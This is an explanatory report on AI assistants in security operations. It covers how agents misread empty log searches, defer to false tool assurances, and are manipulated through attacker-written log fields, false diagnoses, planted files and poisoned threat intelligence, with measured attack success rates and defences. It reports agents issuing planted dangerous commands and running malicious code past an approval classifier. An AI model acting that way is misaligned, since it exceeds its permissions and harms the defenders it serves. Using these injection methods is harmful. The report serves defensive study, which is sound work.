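A search may return nothing because nothing happened, or because the computer did not log that kind of event, the log has expired, the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled a name, or someone deleted the record.

How far an empty result should lower suspicion depends on how likely the search was to find something if there had been an attack. Call that probability s. If the search would certainly come back empty without an attack, then

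odds of an attack after an empty search = odds before × (1 − s).

Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being an attack. If the search would catch 95% of attacks, an empty result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it would catch only 37%, roughly the share of actions in the table above that could be established from network logs, an empty result lowers the chance only to 6.5%. If the SOC never kept the relevant log, s is zero and the chance stays at 10%.

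Agents can handle missing logs properly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol could search only network logs, and it found no records for two of its three leads because they came from endpoint logs. It did not invent a chain of events on the computer, and it listed data theft as a hypothesis. The attack had ten actions, of which the network logs could establish seven, and the agent's citations supported six of those seven.

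GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, did much worse in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). The paper's benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, contains 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, 225 of them from an attack. The agent has to search a working SIEM and then escalate or dismiss each alert. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the model's work. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

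Empty searches account for many of the misses. An agent using the usual loop of query, result and next query dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Across all five methods, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. Of these, 211 (18.4%) were attacks, nearly the same as the 18.0% share of attacks among all alerts. An empty search was therefore practically no evidence here that an alert was harmless, yet the agents treated it as a reason to close the case. Roughly four in five of these dismissals were still correct because most alerts were harmless.

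### Not knowing what is normal

An agent can also find the right records but misjudge them because it lacks information about the organisation's routine, as with the model that flagged the nightly backups. Tsegai and colleagues describe an agent that investigated an alert about a successful mail login. It found seven logins to one account from one internal address within three minutes, ruled out a person logging in by hand, and proposed a verdict of attack with 95% confidence. A second component identified that a mail program reconnecting automatically would produce the same pattern, and the system correctly dismissed the alert.

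General knowledge of mail programs was enough there, but it would not have been enough to recognise a security test that the SOC had ordered or a maintenance job that an administrator had approved by phone. To recognise such cases, an agent needs a list of planned changes, account roles and the purpose of each machine, and ALERT-BENCH does not provide one. Most of its harmless alerts concern mail logins and routine network events, so a good score gives little evidence of how well an agent handles the local exceptions that take up much of an analyst's day.

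### Does a second look help?

In the ALERT-BENCH experiments, making the model review its own verdicts introduced more errors than it corrected. One review method changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. With the first method, 74 of the 95 changes were made without any new record, so the model had mostly reinterpreted the records it already had.

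Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among three roles. An investigator gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A challenger sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge makes the decision or asks for more evidence. To dismiss an alert, the system needs either positive evidence that the activity is harmless or a sufficiently complete search, and an empty result can count as a gap. With the same GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

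The larger gain, the drop in missed attacks, seems to come from how the investigator searches and how it interprets an empty result, though the experiment did not test those separately. The debate between the components probably did not reduce the misses, since the investigator alone and the full system each missed four attacks on a subset with 54 attack alerts. The challenger and judge together did cut false alarms from five to one.

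The benchmark is also easier than it looks. Two alert types, both about rejected web requests, account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that escalated only those two types would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which beats every agent in the study. AIDA still performed well on a second recording with different attacks, missing 1 of 20 attack alerts, though that sample is small.

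AIDA's 95% precision would not hold in an ordinary SOC either. It escalated about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. If only 0.01% of alerts came from attacks, as at the supercomputing centre in Illinois, fewer than 1 in 100 of its escalations would concern real attacks.

The choice of model also matters. Under the same procedure, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts in the subset, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B caught 33. The study did not test any of the strongest current models, so its miss rates are a poor guide to how well those would perform. Its lesson about empty searches is more useful, because an analyst can check any report for that mistake by asking which searches returned nothing and whether the logs being searched existed.

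### When one tool's error becomes another's evidence

Security tools increasingly use each other's output as input. In the system that Eilertsen and colleagues built, one model call summarises the query results and another gives a verdict based only on that summary. If the summary leaves out the decisive record, the verdict cannot take it into account. A similar problem arises when an assistant reads a classifier's "likely benign, 92%" before it looks at the logs. If the two agree, the analyst seems to have two opinions, but the assistant may be doing little more than repeating the classifier's.

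The best measurement of this effect comes from a neighbouring field, the search for security flaws in program code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) asked language models to judge C and C++ functions using notes from an analysis program. The functions came in 916 pairs, each containing a version with a known flaw and the repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors produced 16,572 audits.

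The notes list risky operations and the safety checks that protect them. For some audits, Liu and Gao falsified the notes. In a false assurance, they recorded a missing check as present, and even gave a line number for it. In a false alarm, they recorded an existing check as missing. In both cases, the model could have found the error by reading the function it was given. Liu and Gao always compared the results with those from true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone cannot explain the difference.

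False assurances that code was safe made several models miss more flaws. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Detection also fell significantly for four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations, and sometimes raised it. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions after a false alarm, compared with 67% after true notes. It disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms and 28% of its answers to false assurances.

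Liu and Gao suggest that a model looks for a check when told it is missing, but has a reason to move on when told it is there. Research on automation bias describes the same habit in people. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to verify the claims, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, which supports their explanation. It could usually spot a false assurance, but in an ordinary audit it often didn't look. Ability may still explain part of the gap, since proving that a check is absent means reading more code than finding one that is present.

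The effect varied by model. Kimi-k2.6 called nearly everything vulnerable, and neither kind of false note changed its answers much. Qwen-plus also flagged most functions and at first seemed unaffected, but on a fresh set of functions it dropped 11 points when given false assurances. The effect on deepseek-chat in that set was only 6 points, which could be chance.

Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify did not reliably help. It raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances by 18 points in the first experiment, but on new functions the gain fell to about 7 points and was no longer statistically significant. A separate checking step did better. One call to the model compared every note with the code, and a second call did the audit with the refuted notes marked as contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat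 and from 78% to 84% for qwen-plus, though the qwen-plus gain was not statistically significant.

When Liu and Gao tested the checking step on true notes, it confirmed 90% of the assurances but wrongly refuted 45% of the warnings. These errors did not reduce deepseek-chat's overall accuracy with true notes. But a checker that rejects nearly half of the valid warnings could do serious harm in a SOC, so a team would have to measure its error rate before relying on it.

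No one has tested whether assistants defer to false assurances about alerts as they do about code. The problem could well be worse in a SOC, because an assistant auditing code can see the whole function, while one investigating an alert may not have opened the log that refutes a benign verdict. A cautious design would have the assistant investigate before it sees the classifier's verdict, then check any "benign" verdict against the logs.

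## Can an attacker write to the evidence that the assistant reads?

Outsiders write part of an organisation's logs, because logs record what outsiders do. When someone fails to log in to a website, the server typically stores the time, the visitor's network address, the username they typed and the "user agent", a line of text that their browser sends to identify itself. The visitor can't set the server's clock and can only use an address they control. But they can type anything as a username, including a sentence, and replace the user agent with any text. Outsiders can also choose the text in the web addresses they request, the domain names they look up and many email headers.

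The server keeps this text word for word, as it should, since defenders need to know exactly what someone tried. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that the attacker therefore writes part of the cloud logs. Even the names of stored files come from whoever creates or requests them.

When a language model reads the logs, an attacker can use these fields for prompt injection, which means planting text so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted comment. This can produce a false assurance or a false alarm. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (2025) describes a security tester who got assistants to invent attacks as a distraction, and to alter or hide real ones.

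Researchers first studied prompt injection in web pages and documents, where an attack depends on the victim's assistant opening the right one. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, argue that logs are an easier route. A SOC collects hostile traffic on purpose, and one request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it. Even a blocked request can reach the assistant. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) describes laboratory demonstrations in which a security service correctly blocked a request but kept its text in a log, where an agent later read it.

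### From a web request to the prompt

Suppose an attacker puts a sentence into the user agent of a web request. The server writes it to the log. The SIEM splits the log line into named fields and, if a detection rule fires, copies the user agent into the alert. The assistant's software then assembles a prompt from the vendor's instructions, the analyst's question and the alert. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text.

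Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, consider the step from the SIEM into the prompt the most critical, because models struggle to tell an operator's instructions from the data beside them. The attacker's sentence also arrives from the SOC's own SIEM, so nothing about its delivery suggests an outside source. Poisoned threat intelligence can reach the prompt by a similar route.

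Researchers have used logs to get injected text into commercial products. Tenable (2025) found that text an outsider put in the user-agent field of a request could reach Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for managing cloud systems, when a customer asked it about log entries. The customer would see the text only after clicking to open the full entry. SecurityWeek reports that Google has patched the weakness. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* (2026), a similar test used Windows event logs and a Microsoft product, and Microsoft judged the problem below its threshold for immediate repair. These demonstrations show that the route exists, but not that criminals use it.

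### Four kinds of injected text

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often such text works. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing and attempts to slip database commands into a website. They added text to one field of each malicious log, always a field that an outsider controls, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, process the logs one at a time. The text came in four classes:

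- A plain command tells the model to disregard its instructions.
- A false claim of authority poses as a note from senior SOC staff.
- Imitated formatting makes the log entry seem to end early, with an official-looking result after it.
- Disguised code makes a command look like encoded or machine-generated text.

The model either labelled the log, summarised it or recommended a response. A label counted as corrupted if it was "benign". A summary counted as corrupted if it accepted the injected text, left out the attack or ended by wrongly giving the all-clear. A recommendation counted as corrupted if it was to do nothing or not to escalate.

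Pandey and Bhujang ran each task with no defence and with each of three simple defences. The first put tags around every field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third used the tags without the filter and limited the output to a few set labels or prewritten sentences. This made 48 combinations, each tested on 120 malicious and 80 harmless logs. The table gives the share of malicious logs for which the injection succeeded. It omits disguised code, which never worked.

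| Task | Injected text | No defence | Tagged fields | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Plain command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Plain command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
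| Response | Plain command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response | Imitated formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The model never labelled a malicious log benign when the added text was disguised code or a plain command, the best-known form of prompt injection. When there was no defence, false claims of authority led it to label 82 of 120 malicious logs benign. The model could evidently recognise the kinds of attack in these logs, so the false claims almost certainly caused the 82 errors.

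Averaged over all tasks and classes, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed output, which Pandey and Bhujang call their strongest defence. But this average includes one class that never worked and another that rarely did, and an attacker would pick the class that works best. Counting only the most successful class for each task, the average over the three tasks falls from 68% to 30% with fixed output and to 26% with the filter. For labelling, the tags did at least as well on their own as with either addition. The experiment did not combine the filter with fixed output. Differences of less than 7 to 9 points could be due to chance.

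### How a summary can hide an attack

Imitated formatting corrupted 96% of undefended summaries, although Pandey and Bhujang counted an explicit "benign" label in none of them. If the model takes the forged result for a real one, it may leave out the database command and describe only ordinary web traffic. A monitoring tool that searched summaries for the word "benign" would miss such a summary. The one corrupted summary that Pandey and Bhujang print does call the log benign, so their count of explicit labels may be too low, but their scoring also caught many summaries that left out the attack or played it down.

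In the accountant's case, an attacker who sets up mail forwarding may also be able to name the forwarding rule, and that name may appear in the log. If text in the name led the model to skip the record, the summary could omit the forwarding even if every sentence in it were true.

A summary is also a more efficient target than a label. Suppose an intrusion leaves ten records, the model labels each one separately, and each injection has an independent 68% chance of success. The attacker then has only about a 2% chance of getting all ten labelled benign. If one summary covers all ten records, a single injected text might be enough, although the other nine records could also reveal the attack. Pandey and Bhujang did not test this, since their model read one log at a time.

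Their logs were artificial too. Real systems cut off long fields and alter unusual characters, which could break an injection or occasionally help it. The only model they tested was small and is now old. Its age is a reason for caution, because a simulated analyst they built from earlier research predicted that plain commands would get 92% of undefended malicious logs labelled benign, whereas the real figure was zero.

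### Tests on newer models

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 and a lighter model, flash-lite. It compared each case containing injected text with an identical case without it. In the first round, flash-lite read injected text in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in 7, and neither closed a case because of it. In a harsher round, every field of the attack that an outsider could write to contained injected text. Flash-lite closed one case because of the text, but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and escalated the cases with injected text as malicious.

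These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. An attack with a true success rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of failing in all 13 cases. Most of the injected strings were also plain commands, which had already failed to change GPT-4o-mini's labels, and the researchers call them a weak test.

More carefully disguised text worked much better in an April 2026 test of eight models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave each model cloud logs and system repair tools, and planted harmful commands in the logs. Some of the planted text was explicitly labelled as an override, while some looked like a routine repair note that cited an internal procedure. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran. Each model had 160 trials.

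| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Recognised the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 72% |

Disguising an injection made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted one obvious injection in all five trials but obeyed another, disguised as a procedure, in all five. Even when a model recognised an injection, its response was not always safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the suspicious part of a planted command and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

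Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued a different dangerous command in 19% of trials. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the injected text probably influenced its investigation without controlling it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs (18%) as with injected ones, so its total is weak evidence about the effect of injection.

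When Shah told the models to investigate and report but not to repair anything, seven of the eight issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials. The eighth, Llama, issued it in 30%. Shah counted only commands, not reports that recommended the planted repair. Those recommendations would be the main danger in a SOC where people make the decisions.

### A false diagnosis instead of a command

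*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examined the advice given by agents for AIOps, or AI for IT operations. These agents read telemetry to find out why a system is failing and propose a repair. They look for faults rather than intruders, but they read the same kind of logs as a SOC's assistant.

The simulated attacker had no account or inside knowledge. It sent faulty requests to a public website, which recorded errors containing text from those requests. The text gave a plausible but false explanation of the errors and recommended a harmful repair, such as going back to software with a known security flaw. The many errors could also set off the alert that started the agent's investigation.

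Pasquini and colleagues combined three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agents proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials. A separate model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. The attack succeeded less often against the newer model, GPT-4.1, than against GPT-4o, but it still succeeded in 84% of the GPT-4.1 trials.

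In the same setting, the researchers tried ten well-known forms of ordinary prompt injection on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. In more than half of these trials the agent identified the text as malicious and often suggested countermeasures. A command to abandon the task is easier to notice than a false diagnosis, which seems to help the agent finish its task.

Agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the attacker's explanation. An analyst who checked that detail would find it correct and might trust the rest of the report. The study did not test whether people accepted these reports.

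The attack success rate may not carry over to a SOC. Pasquini and colleagues expect the technique to transfer, which seems likely because the software is similar, but a security assistant is designed to handle hostile text, unlike an agent that looks for a broken server. The attacker's aim also matters. An attacker who wants the defenders to make one harmful change can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, but one who wants to stay hidden has to avoid failed attempts that would draw attention.

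### Files written for AI scanners

SOCs also use agents to examine suspicious files and software updates, whose authors can include far more text than fits in a log field. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added undisclosed text directing AI coding agents to delete code. According to the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, Claude Code detected the text and stopped, but other agents did not. The maintainer was targeting programmers' assistants, but a security scanner that read the same package would also have read the text.

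Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* dates the publication of the institute's own research, known as Friendly Fire, to 8 July 2026 and names the researchers as Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov. They added a malicious program to a copy of a real open-source library, along with files that resembled normal documentation and security tools. They then asked two coding agents to test the library's security. Both agents ran the malicious program on the user's computer without asking for permission.

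The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, tested with three models including Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both ran in a mode where a classifier approves commands it rates as safe, so both the classifier and the agent failed. The researchers had designed the files for Claude Code, but the same files also worked against Codex. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injection, and neither model found it.

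Friendly Fire is a proof of concept, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it would. Like the false diagnosis in Pasquini and colleagues' study, the planted files offered the agent help with its task. If a SOC had asked such an agent to review an update like 3CX's in 2023, a similar attack could have infected the SOC's own computer and led the agent to report that the update was safe.

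The AI Now Institute concludes that organisations should not use AI agents in sensitive areas such as cyber defence, because models cannot reliably separate instructions from untrusted data and no change to the model will fix this. The demonstration is good evidence against letting an agent run unknown files on an important computer, but weaker evidence against all use of agents, because the surrounding software can limit what an agent reads and does. The researchers argue that even a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky programs, can have flaws. They cite recent flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, though their own attack did not break out of one.

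### Marking and escaping an outsider's text

Labelling fields by origin helps, but an attacker may be able to forge the labels. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple check of data origin in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. They conclude that the software around the model must attach the label when a tool returns data, and must not rely on any statement of origin inside the text.

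A model can also lose the label when it summarises a long investigation. If the software marks a whole summary as untrusted because it includes one untrusted record, nearly every summary in a SOC will carry the warning and analysts will learn nothing from it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the origin of each claim.

Manivannan and Alharthi propose a similar division for cloud logs. The software would group events by the fields that the cloud provider fills in, such as the account and the network address. It would shorten and escape the fields that an outsider fills in, then pass them to the model as data. Escaping means replacing special characters so that text inside a field cannot close the field's tag and be read as something outside it. Their prototype groups events as proposed but does not handle the outsider's fields as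 proposed.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping, which should stop some imitated formatting, although they did not test it separately. A language model may still treat a forged heading in plain words as real, because it interprets text rather than following strict rules about where a field ends. Escaping also doesn't stop a false diagnosis, which needs no special characters.

### Filters and fixed answers

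Commercial filters for prompt injection did badly on logs. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught 1 of 32 injected texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the texts look routine. Pasquini and colleagues tried three detectors on their false diagnoses, and two caught none while the third caught 15%.

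Those three detectors did not flag any harmless text. A hit was therefore strong evidence of an attack, but a pass was little evidence that the text was safe, as with 3CX's clean virus scans. A SOC should treat a detected injection as a reason to investigate, since ordinary visitors have no reason to address messages to its software. Silently deleting the text would destroy that evidence. Gazani and colleagues' design instead moves suspicious text to a separate field, keeps the details of the event and shows the attempt to the analysts.

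In the second layer of their design, a language model checks the alert for injected instructions before answering, then checks its own answer. This can catch wording that a fixed pattern misses, but the checking model also has to read the attacker's text. Shah and Kathrotia warn that attackers can target such checks with prompt injection.

Fixed output forms stop the model from repeating an attacker's sentence to the analyst, but they act too late to prevent a wrong judgement, so the model can still choose the wrong label from the list. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, false claims of authority corrupted 33% of labels with fixed output and 15% with the tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a restricted choice leads the model to choose "benign" more often, but they did not test this explanation. Fixed forms are more useful for limiting what an assistant can do.

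### Keeping the text away from the model

The most effective defence in these studies was to remove outsiders' text before the model read it. Pasquini and colleagues first sent a unique marker through every input they could find on their test websites, then searched the telemetry for it. Their software built templates that recorded where the marker appeared. When an agent later requested a log, the software replaced the text in those places with neutral labels, such as "User 12". The same text always got the same label, so the agent could still see that two events involved the same username.

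None of the earlier attacks worked against this defence. It also had little effect on the agents' performance. Over 36 runs on ordinary faults, an agent succeeded 18 times without the defence and 17 times with it. The main weakness is that an attacker who finds an input the defenders missed can still get text through. Defenders have the advantage of knowing their own system, but they would have to repeat the search for inputs as the system changes.

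The defence is harder to apply in security work because it relies on outsiders' text being of little use in diagnosing a fault, and in a SOC that text is often the evidence. If the software replaces a requested web address with "Address 16", the model does not receive the database command inside the address.

*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a system that could reduce the exposure while still searching all the evidence. The model reads a few sample lines to learn a log's format, then writes a program that searches the full log, so most of an outsider's text never reaches the model. But an attacker could get a line into the sample and might then influence the program, which runs on the defenders' computer. Sieve's designers suggest removing suspicious text from the samples, having a person review important programs, and generating the program several times to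 compare the results.

A SOC could also use fixed rules to inspect the raw text and pass only the findings to the model, for example that a web address contains a database command. This would keep the attacker's sentences out of the prompt while preserving some of their value as evidence, and the analyst could open the original whenever a finding mattered. But the model would receive evidence only of attacks that the rules were written to detect, and one of the main reasons to use a language model is to spot other attacks.

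## Can an attacker corrupt what the system has learned or looks up?

Even if no outsider's text reaches a SOC's assistant through the logs, the assistant still depends on threat intelligence and examples of past attacks. An attacker can publish false intelligence for it to look up, or corrupt the examples it learns from. An attacker can also shape a file so that a trained classifier misjudges it, or set off so many alerts that nobody reaches the one that matters.

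### A false report in the library

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a library of documents and adds the results to the language model's prompt. When an analyst asks about a web domain, for example, the software retrieves the passages most similar to the question. This lets the model use information newer than its training, but a passage can closely match the question and still be false.

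An attacker could publish a blog post calling a new domain harmless before using it in an attack. The SOC's software collects the post along with thousands of others. When the domain later appears in an alert, the post is the best match because nobody else has written about the domain. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented security blog, and one post was enough to make the model call the domain benign. Such a post needs no hidden commands, so a filter for prompt injection may miss it.

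### Can experts spot a fake report?

The best-known test with expert readers, *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021), is now old. It used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The researchers trained the model further on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports about skilled attackers. They then gave it the first sentence of a real text and had it write the rest. One result described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian.

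Ten cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 56 texts, half of them real, without looking anything up.

| | Judged true | Judged false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 206 | 74 | 280 |
| Machine-written texts | 220 | 60 | 280 |

The participants accepted about three quarters of the texts (79% of the fakes and 74% of the real ones), so the fakes were not especially convincing. They were right in 266 of 560 judgements, or 47.5%, which is close to random guessing. The paper also states an accuracy of 36.8%, which does not match its own counts.

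Analysts at work can search for a second source, which would quickly have exposed the mistake about APT41. But nobody usually asks them whether a report is fake. The fakes that participants caught contained more language errors than the ones they accepted, and newer models make few such errors. GPT-2's falsehoods were also accidental, whereas an attacker would choose falsehoods that help the attack.

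Ranade and colleagues also fed a fake text about the 2020 SolarWinds hack into software that builds a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. A search for campaigns that relied on a certain kind of click then wrongly returned SolarWinds. The graph stored the false connection alongside true ones but did not keep the clumsy sentence that might have made a reader suspicious.

Later evidence on human readers is limited. Jia and colleagues cite *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that people could not distinguish generated intelligence from real, whatever their background. But *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, still cites the ten-person experiment from 2021.

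### Agents that follow a planted report

More recently, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested AI agents in *Poisoned Playbooks*. They gave the agents hacking exercises and real software flaws to analyse, with a library of 8,651 write-ups to consult, and planted false write-ups, each taking 30 to 60 minutes to produce. When the library held no correct write-up of the same exercise, Claude adopted the false claim in all five exercises tested, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine. In four of the nine, the claim gave false assurance by leading the agent to dismiss a real flaw.

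Whether an agent accepted a planted claim depended mainly on what it could check. Agents could reject a claim if the program's code contradicted it. Claude Opus 4.6 also rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted, apparently because it had more background knowledge of the subject. But both versions accepted claims about things they could not inspect, such as the behaviour of an outside component. Park and colleagues found that telling the agent to verify claims, or retrieving several sources, helped when better evidence existed, but helped less with new flaws about which little had been written.

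These agents were looking for flaws rather than triaging alerts, and the researchers favoured the attacker by withholding correct write-ups. However, a SOC is in much the same position when an attacker uses a new domain that no correct report covers yet.

### Poisoning a shared database

According to *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), analysts typically need an authoritative outside database, such as VirusTotal, to verify the technical details that language models extract from threat reports. In one example, a model mistook a software revision's identifier for a malicious file's fingerprint. But VirusTotal, the scanning service that 3CX relied on, accepts files from the public, including attackers.

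MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a case from 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had used a code-rewriting tool to make many variants of one sample and uploaded them to VirusTotal within a short time. Most of the variants would not run, yet several security vendors began to label them as that ransomware.

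The immediate effect was a batch of false alarms about broken files. ATLAS lists the culprit as unknown and reports no motive or harm to any particular SOC. The case shows why agreement between vendors can mislead. If five products learn from the same uploads, their matching verdicts may be little more evidence than a single verdict. The researchers uncovered the manipulation partly because the variants had arrived together and had the same compile time.

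### Scoring the source

A report's source might indicate whether the report is true when the text alone doesn't. Jia and colleagues' method, AuthRank, gives every document in a library a credibility score. It adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

Threat reports often lack such links, so a language model compares pairs of documents on similar subjects. If the newer one seems to continue the older one's discussion, the software counts this as a citation, with a weight between 0 and 1. With n documents in the library, each document's score is

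0.15/n + 0.85 × (the shares it receives from documents that cite it).

A citing document divides its score among the documents it cites, in proportion to the weights. An uncited document gets only 0.15/n. Once a document reaches a set age, it loses 1% of its original score per month. The software then adds the average score of the author's earlier documents to each document's score and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1.

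To answer a question, the software retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores. It also gives the model the scores, with instructions to take them into account.

Jia and colleagues tested AuthRank on a library of about 300 excerpts. For each of five questions about known hacking groups, they planted ten passages that supported a false answer.

| Question | True answer | Planted answer | Best genuine source | Best planted source | Result |
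|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's affiliation | Russia | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| Fancy Bear's nature | State-sponsored | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Lazarus Group's targets | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
| Scattered Spider's purpose | Crime | Testing companies' security | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
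| Meaning of "Scattered Spider" | A criminal group | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

The model declined to answer the question about Scattered Spider's purpose because the search returned only planted passages. AuthRank can reorder what a search finds, but it cannot supply a document that the search missed. Declining to answer is safer than repeating the false claim, but the planted passages still kept the true answer from the analyst.

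In the test with the new domain, AuthRank changed the answer from "benign" to "unknown", the correct answer given what the library contained. On a much larger set of general questions, it raised accuracy by about 10 to 15% in most cases.

The five questions are too few to give a success rate, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. They also concern famous groups that a model may have learned about in training, and the results include no comparison run without the scores. In two of the four correct cases, the top source was Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit.

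AuthRank also gives a low score to the first true report of a new attack if the report's author is unknown. Jia and colleagues call this a real drawback, because first reports matter most in threat intelligence, but they did not measure how often it happens. They also assumed that the attacker does not know about the scoring. An attacker who does could impersonate a respected author or publish several documents that support one another. The single post about the domain scored only 0.05, while the highest-scoring passage in each set of ten planted passages scored between 0.22 and 0.33, so mutual support may already have raised the planted passages' scores. Jia and colleagues suggest starting from a small set of verified authors, or requiring several authors to agree.

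### Why a consistent report can still be false

A SOC can also check whether a report uses a valid format and whether its claims fit together. These checks would catch careless fakes, such as the many GPT-2 texts that linked unrelated products and attack methods. *KGV* (2024) combines a language model with a knowledge graph to judge a report's credibility. Comparing a report with known facts can reveal a contradiction, but it cannot confirm a new claim.

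Fahim and Hossain (2026), in *Coherence by Construction*, show that records of invented attacks can score perfectly on checks of format and consistency. In their software, language models play an attacker and a defender on an imaginary network, and fixed rules decide which actions succeed. The software records the events in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat intelligence. All 50 records from this simulation passed the format check and averaged 1.00, the highest possible score, on eight rules about matters such as how attackers, malware and targets should be connected.

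Fahim and Hossain also prove a limit on such checks. Suppose a check computes a score, f(x), from x, some features of a record. If x has the same distribution for a source that produces only coherent records and a source that produces only incoherent ones, then f(x) does too, so no cut-off can separate them.

Their theorem is about the coherence of artificial data, but the same reasoning applies to the truth of a report. An attacker can copy an accurate post about a harmless domain and change only the domain's name. A check that uses only the two posts cannot tell which is true. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as who registered the domain and what the SOC's own computers did after contacting it.

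If the system stores each claim with its author, its date and what the author observed first-hand, an analyst can see that ten articles repeating one blog post are a single source, or that a post calling a domain harmless appeared shortly before the domain was first used.

### How a wrong closure becomes a training label

A classifier can learn from false examples, just as an assistant can look up false reports. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* defines training data poisoning as modifying the data or labels a model learns from. The attacker doesn't always need access to the training files. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, and in 2016 users got it to produce abusive language by sending it abusive messages. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

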